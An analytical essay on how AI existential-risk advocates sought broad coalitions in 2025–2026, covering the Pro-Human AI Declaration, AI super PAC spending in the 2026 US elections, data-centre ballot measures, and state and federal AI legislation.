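Some people in AI safety now advise their colleagues to go to town halls, unions, churches and discussion groups and talk to people there as equals. They say advocates should listen to people's own reasons for worrying about AI and give them a real share in deciding what to demand. They particularly warn against correcting people straight away.

Data centres show why it is difficult for existential-risk advocates to win support while staying honest. In September 2025, hundreds of people went to a planning meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, to oppose a billion-dollar data centre. More than a hundred spoke, and nearly two-thirds of them mentioned water. Many existential-risk advocates think, correctly, that fears about water are exaggerated, but an advocate who said so at the meeting would have alienated the audience. Still, treating people as equals can't mean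 agreeing with claims one believes are false, and the advocate could have talked honestly about electricity, which data centres use a lot of.

The electricians in Virginia would be harder to persuade, because they have more to lose. Backing a moratorium on data centres would mean apprentices voting against their own jobs, whereas mandatory safety tests would not affect most of that work. An advocate who talked to them first would learn this quickly and might bring a different demand.

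There is little record of existential-risk advocates trying to persuade unions or the left to take AI risk seriously. Humans First held town halls, but its left-wing and conservative organisers soon split. In London in February 2026, PauseAI marched with a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who fears existential risk, thought most of the speeches were "frankly dumb" and disliked the "generic lefty anti-big-tech" mood. He wanted the groups to be allies but didn't feel that the other side was cooperating, and its members may have felt the same about his side.

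A march in San Francisco the next month drew about 200 people, then the largest AI safety protest in American history, but its organiser had designed it to appeal to employees of AI companies. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* describes a union summit in Washington state in April, where union members from across the state discussed AI with the director of the Tech Institute.

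The closest thing to a direct test is in Pittsburgh, where an organiser with experience in other causes founded a small AI safety coalition in 2026. Its members include an effective altruism group at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Pittsburgh's student Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. The coalition wants the United States and China to sign a treaty on AI. Nobody seems to have reported whether the unions' members discussed the treaty before their unions joined.

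## How opponents came to sign one declaration on AI in 2026

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute brought clergy, bereaved parents, civil-liberties lawyers and the technology editor of *War Room* to a hotel in New Orleans and asked them to agree on principles for AI. The resulting Pro-Human AI Declaration is probably the widest agreement that existential-risk advocates have arranged. The institute had published a much narrower demand three months earlier, and comparing the two offers an unusual chance to measure how much advocates dilute their demands to gain wider support.

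### The October 2025 statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that the work "will be done safely and controllably". The worries in its short introduction range from economic obsolescence to "even potential human extinction".

Besides Bannon and Beck, the signatories included President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry, and the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

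The signers did not all want the same future. The institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Yoshua Bengio on what it would take "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Moore called creating it immoral and "completely unnecessary". Both could sign because the statement leaves open whether anyone should build superintelligence once its conditions are met.

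The institute also released a poll in which 5 percent of Americans supported unregulated development. Tegmark summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which counts undecided respondents as opponents. He could instead have quoted the 64 percent majority in the same poll who said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

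### From a trial in Manhattan to a closed meeting in New Orleans

Tegmark tested the idea of a politically mixed gathering at a small meeting in Manhattan, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), an article for The Verge. He invited Joe Allen to that meeting and then to the one in New Orleans. The declaration was written over several workshops, and the coalition gathered in New Orleans to ratify it, according to the institute's release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026). Randi Weingarten of the teachers' union could not attend but helped draft it.

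Nguyen places the New Orleans meeting in early January. The official text of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* and the organisers' agenda both carry the dates 26 to 28 January, so the later dates are almost certainly right.

About 90 people came, and none of them knew who else the institute had invited until they arrived. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it or who else was there. The secrecy probably made the meeting possible, because progressives could not decline over Allen's attendance and nobody's supporters could object in advance. But it also helped critics who later accused safety donors of manufacturing a movement. Allen seems to have seen this problem, since he told the group that nobody could "engineer a pro-human movement" and that they could only inspire one.

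The institute deliberately invited nobody from the big AI companies. Emilia Javorsky, who runs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to dominate any meeting they attend because of their size and money. By contrast, the institute had brought more than 100 technology leaders to Asilomar in 2017, where they agreed on 23 principles for AI. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed those principles, and both went on to lead companies racing to build more powerful systems.

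Marianna Richardson is the communications director of the G20 Interfaith Forum, which signed the declaration. In *Keep the Future Human*, she reports that Anthony Aguirre, the institute's head, opened the meeting by describing a "race to replace" people. He said that companies had come to treat AI as a substitute for human labour, and he described the race to artificial general intelligence as a race to replace human work and the race to superintelligence as a race for power. He argued that people would not keep this power, because superintelligence would absorb it.

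The phrase suited this audience. A parent could think of a chatbot that had replaced a child's friends, and a union official could think of layoffs. Someone who feared loss of control could think of humanity as a whole. Snow and colleagues would call this bridging if the guests already had these worries. Weingarten thought her union did, telling Nguyen that the union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

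Allen was surprised at how quickly people agreed that, for instance, AI systems should not be legal persons and companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment to chatbots. Even the least popular position in the declaration won approval from 94 percent of those present, or all but about five people if all 90 or so voted.

This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because Tegmark had chosen the guests and the workshops had given the drafters a chance to remove anything divisive. Ordinary voters agreed less, with support as low as 69 percent in the Tavern poll.

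### Who was in the room

The organisers' page for the meeting lists 100 people and includes a draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The list is alphabetical and stops at "Tan", so it probably leaves out a few people. Twelve of the 100 worked for the institute and six for the firm that handled the event.

Of the other 82, 11 came from groups whose main purpose is clearly to reduce existential risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety and PauseAI. Adding groups that work on AI safety among other things, such as Encode, brings the count to 24. So between 58 and 71 of the listed guests came from elsewhere. If we include the institute's own staff, people from AI safety groups made up between a quarter and two-fifths of the participants.

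The guests from elsewhere included seven from religious organisations, four from parents' groups, and four in total from *War Room*, the Heritage Foundation and the journal *American Affairs*. Beatrice Fihn, who had led ICAN's campaign for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, also attended. Many of the others worked for foundations, universities or groups concerned with technology policy and civil liberties.

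Only one person on the list came from a union body, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, though the coalition would soon advertise its labour support. Most of the guests were professional staff, so the meeting was more like the advocacy networks Carpenter studied than a union convention.

### What the final text kept and what it lost

The institute published the declaration on 4 March. The official text has 33 principles, although Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports 34. The draft on the organisers' page has 34 because it repeats a principle about companies' honesty. The table sorts the 33 official principles by main subject.

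| Main subject | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, or permanent loss of humanity's options | 7 | Off-switches, no race to superintelligence |
| Children, families and mental health | 6 | No emotional exploitation of children |
| Economic and political power | 6 | No monopolies, shared prosperity |
| Companies' liability, standards and honesty | 7 | Criminal penalties for some executives |
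| Rights, privacy and AI's identity | 7 | No legal personhood, labels on AI-generated content |

Some principles could fit in more than one row. The one on criminal penalties, for example, covers both executives whose systems cause "catastrophic harm" and those who sell prohibited systems aimed at children. But on any reasonable count, only about a fifth to a quarter of the principles address the advocates' main worry.

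The seven include the whole demand from 2025, in nearly the same words. In October the signatories wanted consensus that superintelligence "will be done" safely, which became "can be done" safely in March. The new condition is easier to meet, because scientists might agree that a careful laboratory could build superintelligence safely but doubt that any of the companies racing to build it would be that careful. Nobody seems to have explained the change, and it may be an accident of drafting.

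In other respects the March text is stronger. It rules out designing AI systems that can improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down, with no exception for a scientific consensus. Companies would have to comply long before anyone built a superintelligence. A legislature that enacted only the first of the declaration's five sections would give existential-risk advocates more than they asked for in October. The danger is that a legislature could instead enact only the other four and say it had followed most of the declaration.

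The word "extinction" no longer appears. The preamble instead lists risks to stability, security, prosperity, civil liberties, privacy and democratic government, along with childhood, family, faith and community. The organisers' page credits the draft preamble to the Future of Life Institute, so the advocates, rather than their new allies, apparently softened the message. They did so either to suit the people they had invited or because they expected "race to replace" to work better.

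The unions gave up more of their agenda than the advocates did. Only one principle mentions work, and it requires democratic support for decisions about how AI transforms work and society. The declaration omits the unions' central demands, which concern collective bargaining, employer surveillance and notice of layoffs. Perhaps conservatives would have objected to these demands, though unions can also pursue them elsewhere.

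### What the signatures prove

People and organisations that sign the declaration agree only with the "spirit" of its principles, according to the official text. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology policy, added a note that some provisions on liability and competition would "need elaboration".

Many of the famous signatories did not need persuading in New Orleans, because Bannon, Beck, Rice, Moore, Kim, Fihn and Bengio had already signed the blunter October statement. The declaration added the support of membership organisations, especially the American Federation of Teachers and SAG-AFTRA.

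The institute at first overstated this support. Nguyen's article originally listed the AFL-CIO as a signatory, based on information from the institute. The Verge later corrected the article because the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. The federation's leaders had not endorsed a prohibition on superintelligence, as its signature would have implied.

The list of organisations on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has since grown to about 310 entries. They include Common Cause and Public Citizen, two well-known American campaign groups, but also a sports photography site, a travel blog and an entry that reads "Self". More than a dozen names appear twice. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of the coalition's strength.

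The absences from the list of signatories are more informative. The Heritage Foundation, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints all had staff at the meeting, but none of them signed. Their staff may have liked the text but lacked the authority to sign for their employers, or the organisations may have disagreed with part of it. Either way, high approval at the meeting did not guarantee an institution's support.

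Someone who sincerely signs a statement may still act against it later. Musk signed the institute's 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause, then founded his own AI laboratory.

### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

The institute held its next large event, the all-day Pro-Human Assembly, in public. Several hundred people came to it in Washington on 15 September, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The subject was already at the top of the news because leading AI companies had called for a slowdown the weekend before.

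"When you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes," Sanders said. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, quotes him calling AI regulation "as American as apple pie". Bannon spoke next and said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", a complaint that Sanders makes in almost the same words.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what the government should do. Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and stop selling chips to China. He also thought Congress was too slow and called for executive action, while Sanders was about to introduce a bill.

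Bannon did not present his plan as a step towards a deal, though the pressure from cutting off China's chips could in principle be used to get a treaty. A Chinese government under quarantine might also see little reason to trust American inspectors. The declaration's 33 principles had avoided this dispute by not mentioning China. A prohibition on superintelligence can hardly avoid it, since House Speaker Mike Johnson's main objection to a moratorium was that China would overtake the United States, as reported in NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026).

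Other speakers had narrower aims. Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after using a chatbot, told Axios before the event that parents would not accept a bad AI law in exchange for a good law on children's safety online. Broad coalitions are vulnerable to such trades because Congress can offer one member what it wants at the others' expense. Weingarten's example of a solution was her union's agreement with Microsoft, which would do nothing to keep an AI system under human control.

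### Who acted on the declaration afterwards

Most of the visible money came from the institute. Its advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", began in February, before the declaration came out, and ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina with a budget of up to $8 million. As a charity, the institute could raise the subject with voters but could not endorse candidates.

Ekō's executive director had endorsed the declaration as an individual, and the organization itself worked on the declaration's petition site. In May, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies signed Amy Kremer's letter to Trump, which called on the government to require government approval for dangerous systems. No union or church appears to have announced a large campaign for the prohibition on superintelligence.

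Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could press for child safety on its own, but she wanted allies because lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, religious groups and people from the other party made demands too. That reason holds whatever one thinks of superintelligence, and her union's July resolution on AI left out loss of control.

Her December statement is the best evidence that the declaration influenced a signatory's demands. The ban she requested on recursive self-improvement closely resembles the declaration's principle against systems that autonomously improve themselves, which she had endorsed nine months earlier. She may instead have taken the idea from the AI companies' warnings, since she cited those.

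## What elections and laws show

The American Federation of Teachers also helps fund Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic". Funding election campaigns commits a union to more than a statement does. Three groups of AI super PACs, each with different aims, spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections, and Guardrails Alliance belongs to one of them.

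### Who paid for the AI super PACs

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state AI laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors. The network supports Democrats through one committee and Republicans through another.

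Public First also has an arm for each party, but it wants binding safety rules for the companies that build the most advanced AI. It is the network closest to existential-risk advocates, because its backers think advanced AI could be catastrophic. But Anthropic, an AI company, gave $40 million to the network's non-profit, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to the super PACs. Anthropic may sincerely want the rules, but it could also benefit if complying costs smaller rivals more, as Leading the Future's side suspects. Either way, a company's donation is not evidence that anyone has persuaded a political movement.

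Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together spend money to defeat candidates. Guardrails Alliance draws on employees of AI companies, the teachers' union and an association of university professors. A former official of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together. Gage says people in this group think the problem is who controls AI, rather than the technology itself. So the teachers' union has reached the third degree of adoption by spending money, but the cause it paid for is closer to its long-standing dispute with powerful companies than to concern about loss of control.

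By Gage's figures, the two groups that wanted more regulation outspent the industry side on candidates, $44.4 million to $27.9 million, even though Leading the Future had started with about $100 million. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses a different tracker and gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats.

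### Alex Bores loses in Manhattan

The most expensive race was the June congressional primary involving Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's law on advanced AI as a member of the state assembly. Super PACs that favour AI safety spent $19 million supporting him, and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. Public First accounted for about $15 million of the supporting money.

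Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who took 39 percent of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had backed him with $10 million. On election night Lasher told both AI companies that he would not take his cues from them on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". He then promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores.

Leading the Future had therefore paid to replace one supporter of regulation with another. Its spending may still have frightened other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to legislators about what will happen if they lead a push for regulation. Public First failed in its aim of showing that a well-known champion of AI rules could win.

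The two leading candidates in this primary largely agreed on AI, so Lasher's victory over Bores is not evidence that voters either rejected AI safety or demanded it.

### The November results

Democrats won their biggest congressional landslide in half a century. By 6 November they had secured 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, according to Aronoff's *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (2026). The table shows how the candidates Gage lists fared.

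| Network | Candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported three Republicans in competitive races | All lost |
| Leading the Future | Supported candidates in safe seats, and the Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz | Won |
| Public First | Supported four Democrats | All won |
| Public First | Supported five Republicans | One won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Opposed nine Republicans and one Democrat | All ten lost |

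Party explains nearly all of these election results. The Democrats supported by Public First's network won, while most of the Republicans it supported lost. In Florida's 25th district, the Democrat backed by the industry beat the Republican backed by Public First, probably because of party rather than AI safety.

Gage reports that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together went "11 for 11", which counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. She warns that the effect of their money is hard to separate from that of the electoral wave. Husted's race is an especially poor test of their influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep his opponent, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, close to what all the AI super PACs spent on races nationwide combined.

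The most informative defeat may be that of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, because a Democratic wave can't explain a Democrat's loss. But this was one race, and many things besides AI could have decided it, including the candidates.

Cryptocurrency companies also helped Public First's one Republican winner, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, by spending almost $13.5 million against his opponent. The network's clearest gain is probably Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, the California bill that SAG-AFTRA endorsed in 2024. He will represent San Francisco, which would have elected a Democrat anyway, but few members of Congress have worked on catastrophic AI risk for as long as he has.

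Safe seats also make the networks' records look better than they are. White describes how cryptocurrency super PACs spread small sums among candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards loyal politicians and raises the success rate. Candidates backed by the largest of these super PACs won all 74 races in which they were the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

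### What voters were angry about

In the early primaries, Leading the Future and Public First seldom mentioned AI in their advertisements, preferring subjects such as immigration, health care and President Trump, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*. An advertisement about health care can win a vote without persuading the voter of anything about AI. The donors may not mind, because they want friendly legislators, but advocates can't count such a victory as evidence that their message persuades voters.

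Democrats in more than 130 races for Congress or governor ran advertisements attacking technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called the Republican senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and beat her, although Leading the Future's committees had spent $4.8 million on Graham. The advertisements accused Graham of caring more about a data centre than about the cost of living. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia also took hard-line positions on data centres in their campaigns.

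Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and went against the industry in 40. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five communities there, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts.

The result is striking, but campaigners tend to put such measures on the ballot where a project has already angered people, so the count probably leaves out towns that welcome data centres. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists worries about water, electricity, land and noise. These would apply even to a perfectly safe AI system, because it would need the same buildings. A ban in one town may also only send the developer to the next.

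Poll results seem to conflict on how much any of this affected the vote for Congress. In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. In a poll taken after the election by Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, only 1 percent said AI had driven their vote, the lowest figure for any issue on his list (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Both results can be right because, as with Gallup's question, a voter can call AI a major factor and still put the cost of living first. NBC also asked about AI and data centres together, so its figure includes people concerned only about data centres' effect on their electricity bills.

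Buchanan's figure fits a summer survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg reported. AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue in the survey but still ranked 29th of 39.

Andrew Mamo advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan. According to Mills, he said in a Newsweek webinar a week after the election that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. He said they felt that the world was spinning faster and was "less and less in their control". Existential-risk advocates could build on that feeling, but these voters were talking about control over their own lives, as were the people in Seismic's focus groups.

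Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress on AI and found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next morning were AI "boosters". That count alone doesn't show that supporting AI hurt them. If 80 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, for example, about 12 of the 15 losers would be expected to be boosters even if nobody had voted on AI. A better test would compare how boosters and sceptics did in equally competitive districts.

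### How a race could separate the causes

A campaign could learn much more by running an experiment during a primary. The experiment would need a district with no data centre nearby and two leading candidates who, unlike Bores and Lasher, disagreed about AI. Suppose the district has 300 precincts. A group supporting the candidate who wants strict rules would send leaflets about losing control of AI to 100 precincts chosen at random, leaflets about AI and electricity bills to another 100, and leaflets about health care to the rest. All the leaflets would ask people to vote for that candidate.

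Precinct results are public, so the researchers would not have to rely on what voters say about their motives. If similar precincts typically differ by about 5 percentage points after adjusting for past election results, the experiment would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 2 points between two kinds of leaflet. Few leaflets change that many votes, so the researchers would probably have to repeat the experiment in several districts. With $19 million, Public First and its allies could easily have paid for that.

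Even this would only measure votes. To find out whether the leaflets changed anyone's mind about the risk, the researchers would also have to survey people in each group of precincts.

Comparing candidates' margins in November with those in similar districts is also an easy way to learn something that a list of winners and losers doesn't show. Suppose a Republican with Public First's support lost by 4 points, while Republicans in similar districts lost by 9. That candidate did 5 points better than expected and might have been a good investment.

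### Whether AI safety now belongs to the Democrats

The election made polarisation over AI more likely, but Congress has not polarised much. Newsweek found that the average Republican and the average Democrat in Congress had similar positions on AI safety, regulation, jobs and national security. They differed sharply only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on a scale from 1 (most sceptical) to 5 (most enthusiastic).

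Groups sceptical of AI spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Industry groups spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats. A Republican could reasonably conclude from these figures that AI sceptics are opponents, despite what Public First says about working with both parties.

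Democrats have reason to encourage that view. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports a poll in which they had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground districts. Climate Power, which commissioned the poll, wants politicians to oppose data centres, but after such a large win Democrats probably won't examine the figure closely.

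Some conservatives have responded by trying to win the issue back. Two days after the election, Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, argued in the Washington Examiner that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety and could win the issue by 2028 if they wrote Trump's "AI accord" into law (Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*). Spicer wants his party to compete for the cause rather than oppose it, as Leicht feared it would. Competition could produce stronger rules, or a weak law that lets Republicans say they have dealt with the problem.

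The defeat of the Republicans Public First backed may matter more than Spicer's article. Most of them lost because it was a very bad year for their party, but ambitious candidates may remember only that money from a safety group did not save their colleagues. The party also has fewer officeholders left who owe anything to a safety group.

### Which demands became law

By early December 2026, the narrower demands had become binding much more often than the broad ones.

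| Demand | Position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Limits on data centres | Binding in many towns and cities |
| Actors' control over digital replicas | Law in California |
| Protection for children who use companion chatbots | Law in some states, including California |
| Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Law in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Government approval before companies release dangerous systems | No law |
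| A ban on superintelligence | No law; Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have announced a bill |

California's SB 53 is the most important law on the list for existential-risk advocates. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It requires the largest developers of advanced AI to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. One of the causes it lists is a model that evades the control of its developer or user, so an American statute now covers loss of control. But companies can largely decide how much risk is acceptable, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that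 spends billions on computing.

New York's RAISE Act, which Bores co-wrote, lost its strictest provision. The legislature's version would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, and they removed the prohibition. A new state office will oversee companies, which will still have to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

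The broad coalition can't take much credit for either law. Newsom signed SB 53 before the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act before the meeting in New Orleans. Small specialist groups such as Encode had promoted SB 53. Movements had some involvement, since the actors' union had endorsed SB 53's predecessor. Still, these laws are better evidence for Leicht's preferred strategy of separate groups and expert lobbying than for a mass movement.

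### The fight over preemption

The coalition has been more useful in defending state laws than in passing them. Congress can preempt state laws, which means overriding them with a federal law. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a moratorium on state AI laws. That December, Trump instead signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them.

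A president cannot repeal a state's law by executive order, so the order's effect depends largely on the courts. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an explainer from October 2026, treats Colorado as the test case. The dispute there is about automated decisions in areas such as hiring, but a ruling against the state could encourage challenges to the safety laws in California and New York. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since the order and was still doing so at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

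The coalition faced its hardest choice in June 2026, when Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for requiring twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it.

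This bargain might have tempted someone who cared only about loss of control, because federal audits would apply to all four companies wherever they worked, and SB 53 requires no such audits. But a union had little reason to give up state protections for workers in exchange for audits. If the advocates had supported the bill, they would have made the kind of trade at their allies' expense that Megan Garcia said parents would refuse. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI anyway, which made it easier to side with the unions. The alliance would be much harder to maintain if a draft had stricter audits.

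### Sanders's bill and the new Congress

Sanders and Casar announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September, after Sanders moved from warning about jobs to warning about extinction. The act would ban AI that surpasses human intelligence, could overthrow governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands. Companies would have to pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Sanders's Senate office says individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

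Sanders would ban superintelligence permanently, whereas the October 2025 statement set conditions for lifting its prohibition. The demand therefore became stricter when it reached Congress, while legislators had weakened the nuclear freeze. The part of Sanders's proposal about shutdown commands could also cover systems far from superhuman, depending on the definitions in the final text.

Because Sanders and Casar kept the demand intact, their bill has little chance of passing soon. When Sanders announced it, Axios could not say how much support it would get. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse, and they will have to reintroduce it in the next one.

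The election has not yet produced a comprehensive federal AI law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so with 54 seats they would need at least six Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump, who has called fears of rogue AI a "hoax", takes two-thirds of each chamber. If the totals of 6 November held and every Democrat voted in favour, an override would need 13 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. Of the five Republicans on Gage's list of Public First candidates, only Ricketts will have a vote.
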